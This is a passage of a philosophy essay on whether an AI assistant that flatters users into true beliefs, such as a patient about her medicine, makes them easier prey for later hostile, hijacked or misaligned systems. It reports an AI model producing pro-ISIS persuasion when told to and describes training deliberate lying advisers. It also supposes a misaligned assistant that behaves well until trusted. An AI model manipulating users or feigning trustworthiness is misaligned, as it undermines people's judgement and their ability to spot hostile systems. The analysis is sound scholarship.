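The flattered patient's errors may cancel out in a similar way. She gave the trial evidence too little weight, and the assistant got her to give compliments too much weight. She ends up believing the right thing about this medicine, but she is no better at judging evidence about the next one. The flattery would leave her worse off than before only if it also increased one of these errors.

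### When help is too convenient

Clifford imagines a busy man who says he has no time to study the evidence, and answers, "Then he should have no time to believe." Schubert (2015), in *On the ethics of public nudging*, takes nearly the opposite view of how much people can do for themselves. He argues that people have too little attention and willpower to work out what they want without help from their surroundings, so everyone needs some nudging.

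Schubert thinks there can be too much nudging. He thinks open nudging rarely harms autonomy, but he worries more about agency, by which he means people's ability to shape their own character through their choices over time. If others make life too convenient, people may stop making active choices and forget how to make them. He finds nudging easier to justify for basic retirement savings and serious health risks, which matter to almost everyone, than for questions like organ donation, on which people's values differ. It would probably be acceptable for the assistant to nudge the patient to treat her high blood pressure, as long as she could see that it was doing so.

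Schubert says that critics should worry about convenience instead of manipulation. This is a problem for the habit argument, because honest help can be just as convenient. He mentions GPS, which gives people accurate information and may still erode their ability to find their way. Likewise, the explaining assistant could find, assess and summarise the trials so well that its user never has to learn to do this. Lack of practice therefore counts against flattery in particular only if flattered users get less practice than informed ones. They may well get less, since the informed patient at least looks at the numbers and asks questions about them. But if she skips to the conclusion, she gets no more practice than a flattered patient.

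### From one source to others

A habit of trusting one assistant would matter more if it spread to others. Clifford thought that even a trifling belief "prepares us to receive more of its like". He was writing about beliefs, but trusting one source could similarly prepare us to trust others like it. Suppose the flattered patient tries a second assistant that has the same friendly voice and also praises her questions. She has no experience of it, but she trusts it from the start because it resembles the first. Her trust is reasonable if assistants that sound alike tend to be equally reliable, for instance because the same company made them, but much less so if anyone can copy the voice.

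Even a small carry-over could make a large difference. Suppose the user who saw 95 true claims out of 100 gives each of those cases only a tenth of its usual weight when she judges the new assistant. She starts with the equivalent of 9.5 true claims and 0.5 false ones, so she puts the probability that the new assistant's first claim is true at 10.5/12, or 87.5%. Without the earlier experience, she would have put it at 50%. It would have to be wrong ten times in a row before her estimate fell below 50%.

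How far her trust spreads depends on what she learned. She may have learned to trust this assistant, as a patient learns to trust a particular doctor, or she may have learned to respond to flattery from anyone. If the assistant always flatters her and nobody else does, her experience fits both equally well, and the difference will show only when the assistant stops flattering her or someone else starts.

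| What she hears next | If she learned to trust the assistant | If she learned to respond to flattery |
|---|---|---|
| The same assistant makes a claim with flattery | She is readier to believe it | She is readier to believe it |
| The same assistant makes a claim without flattery | She is readier to believe it | She is no readier than before |
| An unfamiliar assistant makes a claim with flattery | She is no readier than before | She is readier to believe it |

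The habit argument as it stands applies only to the response to flattery. It doesn't apply to trust in the assistant, because a source's record of being right is evidence about its next claim. That trust is still risky, since someone could take over the assistant or its developer could change it, but rational persuasion creates the same risk. After a year of accurate explanations, the informed patient may accept whatever the explaining assistant tells her without reading the numbers.

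The flattered patient could find out which of the two to rely on if her assistant sometimes left out the compliments. She might then see that its plain claims were also true 95% of the time, and that the compliments had no bearing on whether a claim was true. She can't make this comparison if the assistant flatters her in every reply.

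## Whether well-meant manipulation helps later hostile systems

A habit of responding to flattery does a patient little harm as long as nobody uses it against her. It is more serious if a hostile system may come along later, because the habit could make her easier to deceive. In computer security, a system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker could get in. Similarly, the attack surface of a person or a population is the set of ways a hostile party could influence them.

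*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) applies the idea to people's understanding of AI systems. Attackers can exploit the gap between what people assume a system does and what they can understand in time to step in. The paper is about the security of autonomous systems, but one of its examples also fits patients' beliefs. A weak password undermines security even if the code has no flaw, because the weakness lies in how people use the mechanism. Similarly, a patient who accepts any claim that comes with a compliment is a weak point even if her assistant works as its developer intended.

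The argument that benevolent manipulation enlarges the attack surface runs as follows:

1. A well-meaning system uses a non-evidential cue to bring people to true beliefs.
2. As a result, they respond more readily to that cue, or to that system, than they otherwise would.
3. A hostile system later gains the use of the same cue or takes over the same system.
4. It then misleads more people than it could have without this preparation, and the harm outweighs the good that the true beliefs did.

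The habit argument is meant to show that well-meant manipulation makes people more responsive to later manipulation. How much a hostile system gains from this depends partly on where that system comes from.

### Where the hostile system comes from

If an attacker breaks into the flattering assistant, or its developer retrains it and the new version gives bad advice, its users will already like it and expect it to be right. Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, points out that a persuader can succeed by becoming the source people trust above others and bringing them back before the effect wears off, without having to convince them permanently in one go. An attacker who hijacks a popular assistant gets that trust and those returning users without having to win them. Retraining can also go wrong without an attacker. Barnes expects that training on simple customer feedback will tend to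 produce systems that tell people what they want to hear.

However, an attacker who took over the explaining assistant would also gain its users' trust. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) accept this as a drawback of making AI systems more truthful. If people trust AI statements enough to base important decisions on them, an occasional falsehood can do more damage. Evans and colleagues argue that the frequent small harms of untruthful systems could still do more damage in total, and recommend extra checks where the stakes are high.

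The two assistants differ more in what the attacker would have to change. The flattering assistant never showed its users any trial results, so the attacker can keep the compliments and replace "this medicine lowers the risk of stroke" with "this medicine does nothing". Users of the explaining assistant expect numbers. The attacker must either stop providing them, which users may notice, or invent numbers that a doctor or another AI system could check. This protects only users who look at the numbers. Evans and colleagues also warn that a conversational system could lie to the people who know least about a topic and tell the truth to those who would catch the lie, so a cardiologist who tried out the hijacked assistant might find nothing wrong.

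A different system might instead imitate the flattering assistant's manner. Evans and colleagues mention that a company could sign its systems' statements with a secret cryptographic key, which would let anyone confirm where a statement came from. That would stop an impostor from posing as the patient's own assistant, but it wouldn't stop an equally charming system that is open about being a different one. Such a system benefits only if the patient has learned to respond to flattery from anyone, so the habit argument matters most in this case.

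The hostile party might also be the company that runs the assistant. It could change owners, or sign a contract with a drug manufacturer and tell the assistant to promote a more expensive pill. The model may not refuse. FAR.AI's *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* tested whether leading models would try to persuade people of harmful things when told to. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, produced empathic and coercive arguments for joining ISIS. The test did not measure whether such arguments would convince anyone.

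This finding weakens one version of the attack-surface argument, in which a developer who builds a benevolent manipulator gives later operators a tool they would otherwise lack. If an ordinary model will attempt manipulation on request, those operators already have the tool. They would still gain an audience used to flattery, and perhaps records of which compliments worked on whom. They would also find manipulation easier to justify. If the company already allows it for users' own good, they can use it to promote the expensive pill once they persuade themselves that the pill is better for users, without having to break a promise never to manipulate them.

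Finally, the assistant may have been misaligned from the start, with aims its developer didn't intend, and may have behaved well only until people trusted it. In that case the manipulation was never benevolent, even though the beliefs it produced were true. A ban on manipulation wouldn't stop such a system from winning trust, which it could do by explaining medical trials honestly for years. The ban would make more difference once the system wanted people to believe something false, such as that an official who had raised concerns about it was dishonest. A system that had always given checkable reasons would then have to fabricate evidence or change its manner, while users of one that had always relied on charm would see no change.

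### Symmetric and asymmetric techniques

Compliments are useful to a hijacker because they work as well for a false claim as for a true one. Scott Alexander's essay on political argument, *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), calls such techniques symmetric and calls techniques that work better for truths asymmetric. Alexander considers violence symmetric because the bad side can punch as hard as the good side. He says the same of documentaries. A health agency can film a smoker who got lung cancer, but a tobacco company can film a man who got cancer from asbestos and was saved by research the company funded. He thinks logical debate is asymmetric because the side that is right can usually offer stronger evidence, at least if everyone involved is charitable, intelligent and wise.

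Suppose one AI system tries to convince a woman of 100 true claims and another tries to convince her of 100 false ones. If both use a technique that works 60% of the time whether or not the claim is true, she ends up with 60 true beliefs and 60 false ones. If the technique works for 60% of truths but only 20% of falsehoods, she ends up with 60 true beliefs and 20 false ones, so three-quarters of her new beliefs are true. Alexander says that people who rely on symmetric weapons, like the first technique, can at best hope to win "by coincidence", because next time the other side may have the better film-makers.

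He doesn't conclude that people should never use them, because the other side will, and refusing would put the good side at a disadvantage. He complains that the gains don't last, and that repeated speeches and documentaries eventually leave everyone back where they started. This claim is weaker than the attack-surface argument. If Alexander is right, flattering the patient may do her no good in the long run, but it doesn't follow that it leaves her worse off.

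Whether a technique is symmetric also depends on the audience. Trial results favour the truth only if the patient, or someone she relies on, can tell real results from invented or carefully selected ones. A statistical argument too long for her to follow may persuade her just as well when it is wrong. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* points out that there may be "no bright line" between rational and manipulative persuasion when someone uses facts selectively.

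Some AI safety researchers have proposed training AI advisers to prefer asymmetric techniques. A developer would have an adviser model argue for some claims the developer knows are true and some it knows are false. A second model, the detector, would learn which features are more common in arguments for the false claims. For example, it might find that lying advisers in a certain setting use one form of argument three times as often as truthful ones. The detector would pass this on to the people judging the claims, and the developer would reward the adviser whenever it persuaded them.

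With a good detector, an adviser arguing for a truth does best by arguing in ways that a liar can't easily copy. An adviser arguing for a falsehood has to imitate those arguments, so success depends on whether the detector improves faster than the imitations. The developer would then release the detector and withhold the lying adviser.

This plan is dangerous because it involves deliberately building skilled liars. Fraudsters could acquire the techniques these liars discover before most people have learned to resist them. A detector trained on questions with known answers may also fail on questions nobody can yet answer.

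Benevolent manipulation would make detection harder. The detector learns from differences between arguments for truths and arguments for falsehoods. If well-meaning systems flatter people into true beliefs as often as hostile ones flatter them into false beliefs, the detector will correctly learn to ignore flattery.

### How manipulation stops being a warning

People could lose a warning sign in the same way. Evans and colleagues make an early version of this point about scams and propaganda. If anyone could easily check whether an AI system met a standard of truthfulness, they write, using a system that failed it "would itself be a warning sign". A person's own AI assistant could automatically block messages from such systems. They are mainly concerned with false statements, and the flattering assistant makes none. But if honest systems also never manipulated anyone, manipulation would be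 just as clear a sign that a system was hostile.

Suppose that 5% of AI systems are hostile and that half of these manipulate people. Out of 1,000 systems, 50 are hostile and 25 of those manipulate. If none of the 950 good systems ever does, any system that manipulates is certainly hostile. If 20% of the good systems manipulate people for their own benefit, that adds 190 more manipulators. Only 25 of the 215 manipulators are then hostile, or about 12%. More generally, if *g* is the share of good systems that manipulate, the probability that a manipulating system is hostile is

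(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × *g*).

| Share of good systems that manipulate | Probability that a manipulating system is hostile |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 72% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 20% | 12% |
| 50% | 5% |

A 12% chance that a manipulative system is hostile is still more than twice the 5% for AI systems in general, so manipulation remains a reason for some caution. But a patient who dropped every system that flattered her would now give up between seven and eight good ones for each hostile one. Once half of the good systems manipulate, they do it as often as the hostile ones, and she can no longer use manipulation to distinguish between them.

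The first few manipulators do most of the damage. The probability falls from 100% to 72% when the share of good systems that manipulate rises from zero to 1%, but it barely changes when the share rises from 20% to 21%. A developer in a market full of flattering assistants can therefore truthfully say that adding one more will make almost no difference. Each of the other developers could have said much the same, just as each driver in a city can say that one car barely affects its air pollution.

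This loss doesn't depend on anyone forming a bad habit. When other people's well-meaning assistants use manipulation, even a user who has never encountered one, and whose judgement is unimpaired, loses a way of spotting hostile systems.

The calculation assumes that people can recognise manipulation. Suppose they spot every real case but also wrongly suspect 5% of the systems that don't manipulate. Even if no good system manipulates, people will suspect about 48 good systems and 26 hostile ones, so a suspected system has about a 36% chance of being hostile. If 20% of good systems manipulate, this falls to about 10%. Manipulation by good systems still makes suspicion a weaker warning of hostility, but the warning was weaker to begin with than the simpler calculation implies.

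Hostile systems could also give up manipulation to avoid detection. People would then catch fewer of them by noticing manipulation, but the systems would lose a useful means of deceiving people. If good systems also manipulate people, hostile systems can keep doing it with much less risk of being caught.

A well-meaning system might preserve some of the warning by admitting what it does. Evans and colleagues suggest that users ask AI systems direct questions, such as "Did you select that statement to convince me of anything?" An assistant that flatters but never lies would have to answer yes or decline to answer, and they think people should be suspicious of systems that decline. A hostile system could lie, and they acknowledge that without reliable tools for looking inside an AI system, people can check its claims about itself only through indirect evidence.

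### Weighing the gain against the risk

Even if benevolent manipulation helps hostile systems, it may do enough good to be worth the risk. Suppose that flattery gives 20 more users in every 100 a true belief about their medicine, and that a hostile system has a 10% chance of reaching these users later. If it does, it will mislead 45 in 100 of them about any belief it attacks, up from 30 without the earlier flattery.

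The flattery therefore costs 15 extra misled users per 100 for each belief the hostile system attacks. Since there is only a 10% chance of this happening, the expected cost is 1.5 users per belief. If all the beliefs are equally important, attacks on 13 beliefs would cost 19.5, slightly less than the gain of 20, and attacks on 14 would cost 21. In general, the expected losses exceed the gain when

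*n* > *G* / (*p* × *d*),

where *n* is the number of beliefs attacked, *G* is the gain in users with a true belief, *p* is the probability that the hostile system arrives and *d* is the number of extra users it misleads.

These numbers are invented, and the answer changes a great deal with them.

| Assumption | Number of attacked beliefs at which losses exceed the gain |
|---|---|
| The original example | 14 |
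| The chance of a hostile system is 2%, not 10% | 67 |
| The attacked beliefs are five times as important | 3 |
| Half of the users who gained the true belief soon lose it | 7 |
| An honest explanation would have convinced 15 of the 20 | 4 |
| The assistant gives users ten true beliefs, with no further rise in vulnerability | 134 |

The original example compares flattery with doing nothing, but an assistant that can flatter a patient can usually also explain the trials to her. If the explanation would have convinced 15 of the 20 users, flattery gains only 5, and attacks on four beliefs are enough to cancel that gain. This assumes that explaining the trials would not also have made users easier to mislead, but it may have done so if it taught them to trust the assistant without checking.

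The last row supports the case for benevolent manipulation. An assistant could use the same compliments to correct many false beliefs, and each correction adds to the gain. If users' vulnerability levels off after the first few corrections, the benefits keep growing while the risk stays the same. However, an equally persistent hostile system might attack more than 134 beliefs in a year of conversations.

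### If people are already vulnerable

The result of the cost test depends on flattery raising the number of misled users from 30 to 45. If the hostile system would have misled 45 anyway, the flattery adds no risk. A defender of benevolent manipulation might say that it would have, since advertisers, politicians and relatives have been flattering people all their lives. This reply assumes that people are already about as responsive to flattery as they can become, or at least that an AI assistant won't make them more so.

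Barnes gives some reasons to think people are more resistant than that. Our ancestors would have done badly if strangers could easily manipulate them, so we shouldn't expect people to be easy to manipulate now. Political canvassing in the United States seemed to have small effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017.

But these are reasons to expect people to resist influence during brief contact with someone they don't trust. Barnes thinks that friends and partners probably influence people's views much more, and that the main limit on persuasion so far has been the time it takes to talk to each person individually. An AI assistant doesn't have that limit, and a year of friendly conversation may wear down the resistance that protects people from strangers.

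The same evidence should also make defenders of benevolent manipulation more modest. If people resist brief persuasion by strangers, a few compliments from a new assistant are unlikely to give 20 users in 100 a true belief. The assistant might need to build a relationship with users first, and a hijacker would want to exploit that relationship.

### If the hostile system is very persuasive

A hostile system that is good enough at persuasion might not need anyone to prepare its victims. Barnes describes an AI that talks to someone who has been warned that it may lie to her and show her fake videos. She talks to it for as long as she likes, and there is about an even chance that she ends up trusting it more than her other sources of information. In 2021, Barnes gave a 15% probability that this would become possible at least a year before AI could make long-range strategic plans, but called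 such estimates "very made-up".

If a system like this misled 90 users in 100 without the earlier flattery and 92 with it, the flattery would add an expected loss of only 0.2 users per attacked belief. The hostile system would have to attack more than 100 beliefs before the losses exceeded the gain. Flattery might make just as little difference to a very weak system, which would fail either way. The attack-surface argument is therefore strongest for systems of moderate ability, which can mislead people who are already inclined to listen but not many others.

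Barnes also considers systems that persuade through a long relationship, such as a companion that users grow fond of or an assistant that has proved useful in daily life. Barnes gives each a 30% chance of arriving in time to matter, twice the figure for the system that wins over people who know it may be lying. These systems depend on trust that takes months to build, so a hostile party would save a lot of work by taking over an assistant that users already trusted.

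### If exposure builds resistance

Benevolent manipulation might even make people harder to mislead, as a mild infection can protect against a serious one. If people like the flattered patient became warier of compliments, a hostile system might mislead 25 users in 100 instead of 30.

This reply assumes that she notices the manipulation and learns to distrust it. In inoculation experiments, psychologists usually warn people that someone may try to mislead them. The flattering assistant doesn't warn her, and its claims turn out to be true, so she has little reason to become wary. The assistant could tell her afterwards what it had done, but then she might also drop her true belief about the medicine.

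### If a good system gets there first

A well-meaning system could use its influence to protect people before a hostile one arrives. Barnes suggests several defences, including AI systems that filter out manipulative content, critical thinking techniques and ways for people to check that they are talking to a human. The flattering assistant might persuade its user to install a filter by telling her that someone so sensible would obviously want one.

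The reply assumes that the defence works however she came to adopt it. This is plausible for a filter, which blocks the same messages whether she installed it because of evidence or flattery. But if flattery persuaded her to install it, more flattery might persuade her to switch it off. The defence would be more secure if the filter blocked hostile systems before they could talk to her.

It is less plausible for a belief such as "compliments aren't evidence". If the patient accepted this because her assistant complimented her, applying it to that conversation would take away her reason for believing it. She might still be better off, since the thought could lead her to look for evidence in future and so find better reasons for it, but she would have to start using it against the assistant that taught it to her.

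The reply also assumes that honest teaching would not work in time. An assistant can explain why compliments aren't evidence, or show its user how to question an AI system, without using flattery. Alexander thinks people who face enemy action need to learn to tell truth from falsehood so well that nobody can fool them. He expects this to be slow, person-by-person work, and says there is no shortcut. There may be time for it if hostile systems are years away, but if they are only weeks away, using flattery to get people to install a filter could be better than leaving them without one.

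## The case for steering people toward the truth

The fragility and habit arguments both rest on a contrast between the flattered patient and an informed patient who has seen the evidence for herself. But the informed patient didn't run the trials, and she probably couldn't spot a mistake in their statistics. She relies on the researchers who counted the strokes, the reviewers who checked their paper and the assistant that summarised it. Levy argues in *Bad Beliefs* (2022) that almost all knowledge depends on other people in this way. Even scientists in their own field rely on methods, tools and data that no single person fully understands.

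Levy uses this to explain why many people reject vaccines or climate science. He thinks they usually reason about as well as people who accept them, but trust worse sources. He compares them to a tourist who gets lost because pranksters tampered with the tourist office's map. The tourist read the map correctly, so lessons in map-reading would not have helped. Levy would rather improve the information people receive. He wants to make it harder for people without expertise to look like experts, and he thinks news organisations shouldn't balance one expert against another when the evidence strongly favours one side.

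### Depending on other people

If a belief is fragile whenever it depends on something outside the believer, nearly every true belief is fragile. Levy, in *Response to Commentators*, accepts that beliefs change "rapidly and effortlessly" when the cues people treat as authoritative change, and that having reliable sources is a matter of luck. He would therefore put more effort into protecting the sources than into helping each person's beliefs survive without them.

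However, some beliefs have more outside support than others. Suppose that each source has a one in ten chance of becoming wrong in a given year, and that one reliable source is enough to preserve a belief. A patient with one source then has a 10% chance of losing her true belief that year. With three independent sources, such as a cardiologist, a pharmacist and a published trial, the chance falls to 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if all three take their information from the same AI system, they may fail together, which would bring the chance back to 10%. Levy's point shows that a belief doesn't have to stand alone, but the flattered patient is still worse off if all her support comes from one assistant.

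Levy's view also suggests an answer to the habit argument. Nobody has time to check every medical claim, so everyone needs shortcuts. Levy thinks it is rational for people to rely more on others' advice when they are tired or distracted, because they are temporarily less expert. He doubts that training people in intellectual virtues would improve their beliefs much. He could tell critics like Meehan, who fear that nudges make people lazy thinkers, that it matters more whether the cues people follow are reliable.

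Some cues are easier to keep reliable than others. A state can punish people who falsely claim to be doctors, which helps keep the title a good sign of medical knowledge. It can't do the same for compliments, which a dishonest assistant can give as easily as an honest one.

### Nudges as advice

Levy denies that most nudges bypass reasoning. He distinguishes first-order evidence, which bears directly on a claim, from higher-order evidence, which concerns how good that evidence is or what other people have concluded from it. In an example he borrows from the philosopher David Christensen, friends split a restaurant bill. One calculates that each owes $43, and another gets $45. The disagreement gives both of them a reason to be less sure, even though it doesn't show them where the mistake is.

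Levy argues that a default setting or a prominent position gives people higher-order evidence because it works as an unspoken recommendation. New employees reasonably assume that the default pension contribution is sensible, and would suspect incompetence if it were 98% of their salary. He interprets a study of lung specialists in the same way. When the specialists read about a patient, 54% ordered a scan. When they read that someone had already ordered the scan, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers called this difference a bias. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence, especially when a case divides specialists almost evenly.

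If Levy is right, refusing to nudge doesn't leave people free of influence. A web page has to list something first, and readers may treat the order as advice even if no one meant it that way. He says opponents of nudging would leave misleading recommendations in place. His earlier article *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019) describes the related defence that if people don't nudge themselves in their own interests, the same processes will tend to work against them.

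This defence applies to the framing of trial results, since every speaker has to put one number first, but not to compliments, which the assistant can leave out. Even if a neighbour is flattering the patient into refusing the medicine, the assistant can respond with the trial results instead of more flattery.

Compliments are also weak evidence about the medicine. They may show that the assistant favours it, and the assistant's opinion is some evidence if it has read the trials. But the assistant has already told the patient that the medicine lowers the risk of stroke. The compliments add no further evidence, so they don't justify any extra confidence they produce.

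The assistant also repeats its claim in every reply. Levy defends people's tendency to believe a claim more after hearing it several times, arguing that a familiar claim is more likely to have come from many sources. This may be a reasonable rule in ordinary life, but it fails when one assistant does all the repeating.

Grundmann (2021), in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, accepts that some nudges work as advice but thinks most do not. For example, people may keep a default only because changing it takes effort. In a reply to critics with the same main title, Grundmann (2021) adds that shoppers would slightly favour products at eye level even if they knew the supermarket had stocked its shelves at random. He also cites Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, in which people compared the lengths of lines. Participants agreed with the obviously false answers of the experimenter's confederates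 37% of the time. Grundmann thinks they were responding to social pressure rather than evidence. He calls his judgement tentative and wants more research on how nudges work.

### What counts as nudging a belief

Part of this dispute is about what a nudge is. In *Nudging for judging that p*, Piedrahita and Vermaire (2025) complain that philosophers have begun applying the idea to beliefs "without sustained attention" to how it should carry over from behaviour. They offer an account of doxastic nudges (nudges that act on beliefs) and use it to clarify how nudges relate to reasons, knowledge and autonomy.

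The idea of a nudge is hard to apply to beliefs because the usual definition is about options. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who made nudging popular, require a nudge to leave every option open and not to change people's economic incentives much. A cafeteria that moves the cake to a lower shelf, for example, still sells it. But a patient doesn't choose her beliefs the way she chooses food, so a definition of doxastic nudges has to say what they must leave unchanged instead.

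Grundmann requires a doxastic nudge to preserve the facts presented to a person and their ability to change their mind in light of further evidence. An assistant that says 944 in 1,000 treated men avoid the disease, instead of saying that 56 get it, passes this test. An assistant that leaves out how many men would get the disease without treatment fails. Flattery passes as long as the patient would still give up his belief if a large new trial found no benefit. Levy would object that changing the frame changes the patient's evidence, because he learns from it what the speaker recommends.

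*Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (Parmer, 2022) uses a narrower definition, under which a nudge has to make it possible for someone to decide by a particular rule of thumb. For example, putting fruit at the start of a cafeteria line lets diners take the first thing that is good enough. Gaining someone's trust or improving her mood does not automatically count. On this definition, the assistant's flattery may not be a nudge, and a successful defence of nudging might not apply to it.

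### Knowledge without reasons

Grundmann argues that a nudge can produce knowledge even if it bypasses a person's reasoning. In his example, the charismatic leader of a political party commits a murder, and loyal party members ignore the overwhelming evidence against him. Alicia, who manages public relations for the court, knows he is guilty. She chooses unflattering photographs and presents the trial so that he seems suspicious. Most members come to dislike him and so believe he did it. Grundmann argues that one of them, Mia, may now know he is guilty.

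Grundmann assumes that knowledge is true belief formed by a safe method, one that could not easily have led to a false belief. Judging a man's guilt by how much you like him is plainly unsafe. But Grundmann counts Alicia as part of Mia's method, so the method is to form beliefs under Alicia's influence. This is typically safe if Alicia knows the facts, wants Mia to have true beliefs, and steers her systematically and effectively.

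Grundmann uses another example to show that a method can include things outside the believer. A man comes downstairs at exactly 8:15 every morning and reads the time from an old clock. On odd days of the month, a demon stops the clock at 8:15 and restarts it later. The man does the same thing every day and is always right, but Grundmann thinks the man knows the time only on even days, when the clock is working.

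On this account, the flattered patient could know that her medicine works, provided her assistant understood the trials, aimed to give her true beliefs, and reliably used flattery to promote true claims. She could know this even if she couldn't answer a sceptical friend. Grundmann presents this conclusion only as conditional on his assumptions about knowledge and methods, because many philosophers reject them.

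Matheson and Joly Chock (2021), in a reply also called *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, find it implausible that someone could know something without the slightest reason to think it true. They compare such a person to Norman, a character invented by the philosopher Laurence BonJour. Norman is reliably clairvoyant but doesn't know it. He finds himself believing, correctly, that the president is in New York, but from his point of view he is right only by accident.

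They also question how Grundmann describes the method. Alicia might be good at changing people's beliefs with photographs but bad at changing them in other ways, and it is unclear which ability should count. And if her campaign persuaded Mia but failed with most of the party, Grundmann's account would seem to deny Mia knowledge because of how other people reacted.

Matheson and Joly Chock suggest that a nudge can instead help someone respond to evidence she already has. Mia had the evidence of the leader's guilt, but her loyalty stopped her from acting on it. If the photographs removed that obstacle, her belief could rest on the evidence even though the photographs triggered it. Similarly, a patient might be too frightened of pills to take in the trial results she reads. If a kind word calmed her and the results then convinced her, her belief would be well supported. She would hold it mainly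 because of the evidence, so it would not be an installed belief.

Grundmann agrees that this is possible but doubts that nudges usually work this way. In his example, dislike would have led Mia to the same belief even without evidence. He replies to the Norman case that the belief seems to Norman like an unreliable hunch, which gives Norman a reason to doubt it. He also says he could define the method separately for each person, so that Alicia's failure with others need not affect Mia. He doesn't claim to solve the general problem of describing methods, but points to solutions other philosophers have proposed.

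His reply about Norman raises a problem for the flattered patient. If she notices that compliments convinced her, she too will have a reason to doubt her belief, and she may stop knowing that the medicine works. She could keep her knowledge if she also learned that the assistant flatters people only into true beliefs, but its flattery would then be evidence that the medicine works.

### Two conditions for a justified nudge

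A more modest defence of nudging is that some nudges are justified even though nudges often produce irrational beliefs. On this view, a nudge is justified if it makes the person more likely to form a true belief without making her more likely to form an irrational one.

The first condition is too weak on its own. Someone who overestimates how often vaccines cause accidents might make a better estimate after hearing a low number, because people's guesses tend to move toward numbers they have just heard. But she would be relying on a number that has nothing to do with vaccines. The second condition is also too weak on its own, since a nudge with no effect would satisfy it.

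Choosing a frame for the blood-pressure trial can satisfy both conditions. If every way of stating the results frames them somehow, the patient will be influenced by a frame whatever the assistant does, and choosing the one more likely to lead her to the truth doesn't make her belief any more irrational. But an assistant in conversation can often show her both versions, and then it can't defend showing only one by saying it had no choice.

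The flattery satisfies the second condition only if the patient would otherwise have formed her belief on equally bad grounds. If she doubts the medicine because a charming neighbour makes fun of it, the assistant replaces one bad basis with another, and at least the new belief is true. But if she is waiting to hear about the trials, the flattery makes her less rational.

Both conditions compare the nudge only with no nudge, so they can justify flattery even when an honest explanation would have worked. They also apply to one belief at a time, so they leave out the later effects that the fragility and habit arguments predict. A defender of nudging could include these effects in the calculation, but would need evidence about how large they are.

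### Reasoning well with a rule of thumb

Parmer argues that people can reason well while responding to a nudge. To do so, they must use a rule of thumb that is good for their situation and be able to set it aside when they see a reason to. For example, it is usually sensible to believe experts. But if a television expert says smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, a viewer who thinks a cigarette company pays the expert's salary should stop applying the rule.

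Parmer derives three requirements for responsible nudges. A nudge should draw on a good rule, involve the person's own view of what matters, and lose its effect when she sees a better reason to decide differently. Parmer knew of no study that had directly tested whether real nudges meet the last requirement.

An assistant can meet these requirements by recommending the medicine prominently, if the patient follows the recommendation because she has good reason to trust its medical advice and would stop following it if she lost that reason. Flattery does worse, because "believe whoever admires you" is a bad rule for judging medicines. It also fails the last requirement if she stays just as convinced after learning that the assistant says the same nice things to everyone.

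### If the environment changes hands

Suppose a drug company takes over the assistant and uses the same methods to promote a useless pill. Like the tourist with the altered map, the patient may respond to the cues as sensibly as before and end up with a false belief. Levy accepts this consequence and is deeply pessimistic about defeating people who pollute the information environment. He also agrees that it matters who designs nudges, and wants more diverse groups to take part. He could still say that the assistant gives the patient advice, since advice can be bad, but it would no longer lead her to the truth.

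Levy thinks people are reasonably good at detecting deception. They are easiest to deceive when they have no motive to check and believe they have no other relevant information. The flattering assistant may leave its user in this position, because it has always been right and has shown her no trial results.

On Grundmann's account, the patient can no longer gain knowledge from the assistant once it stops aiming to give her true beliefs. The risk of a takeover may even undermine knowledge she gained earlier. If attackers nearly took over the assistant on the day it told her about the blood-pressure medicine, she could easily have ended up with a false belief, so her method was arguably unsafe. Grundmann could reply that a hijacked assistant is a different method, just as a stopped clock differs from a working one. Her earlier beliefs would then still count as knowledge, but she still couldn't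 tell which method she was using. He acknowledges that benevolent nudgers miss a chance to make people more resistant to malign ones, but suggests that nudging may still be attractive where education fails.

Parmer warns that a hostile designer can exploit good reasoning as well as bad. For example, a grocer puts his most profitable snacks by the entrance and better snacks, at about the same price, by the tills. Shoppers sensibly save time by taking the first snack that is good enough, so they leave with the worse ones. They could change their approach if they suspected the grocer's motives, but many have no reason to suspect him. Similarly, a patient's flexibility protects her from a hijacked assistant only if something makes her suspicious.

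### From public framing to private conversation

Most of the nudges in this debate, such as ballot papers, pension defaults and cafeteria layouts, are public or at least reach many people in the same form. An AI assistant can choose its words for a single patient, which weakens some of the defences of nudging.

Levy trusts what people learn from one another partly because each person considers whether a claim is plausible and whether its source is competent and well-meaning. A public leaflet about blood pressure gets this scrutiny because pharmacists, journalists and sceptical relatives can all read it and object to its framing. Usually only the patient reads the compliments an assistant writes for them. If a million patients reach the same belief through private conversations with the same assistant, their agreement is little more evidence than the assistant's word alone, although each patient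 may mistake it for a million independent opinions.

Levy's account of nudges as advice also works best where people share an understanding of what a cue means. Employees, for example, know roughly why a pension plan has a default, but a patient can't easily tell whether her assistant put the illness numbers first because it rated them most important or because it has learned that she is easily frightened.

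Grundmann's account is easier to apply to private conversations, since he allows a method to be specific to one person. An assistant that has talked to a patient for a year might steer her to true beliefs more reliably than any leaflet. But his definition of a doxastic nudge requires that she remain able to revise her belief in light of new evidence. A cafeteria display does nothing more once a diner has walked past the fruit, but an assistant can notice that a compliment has failed and try a warmer one, then false urgency. If it can keep going until she agrees, whatever evidence she has against the claim, its influence no longer fits Grundmann's definition or meets Parmer's requirement that she be able to set the rule of thumb aside.

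Private conversation can also make steering easier to defend. An assistant can ask the patient what she wants from treatment, explain why it put the illness numbers first, and show her the other version. A patient who cares more about avoiding daily dizziness than about a small reduction in risk might then decide against the medicine while still correctly believing that it lowers the risk of stroke.

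## The view that such beliefs are stubborn rather than fragile

On the rival view to the fragility argument, people keep installed beliefs even when they shouldn't, because evidence can't change a belief that never depended on it. Trial results didn't convince the flattered patient that her medicine works, so a disappointing new trial may not change her mind.

Philosophers of education developed this view while trying to say how indoctrination differs from teaching. One of them, Thomas F. Green ("Indoctrination and Beliefs," in *Concepts of indoctrination*, 1972), thought that an indoctrinator tries to get students to hold a belief as though evidence supported it, while protecting it from any contrary evidence they meet later. Such students hold the belief non-evidentially. Harvey Siegel, another philosopher of education, adds that a teacher can indoctrinate students even if everything she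 teaches is true. The developer of the flattering assistant therefore couldn't answer the charge of indoctrination by pointing out that the medicine works.

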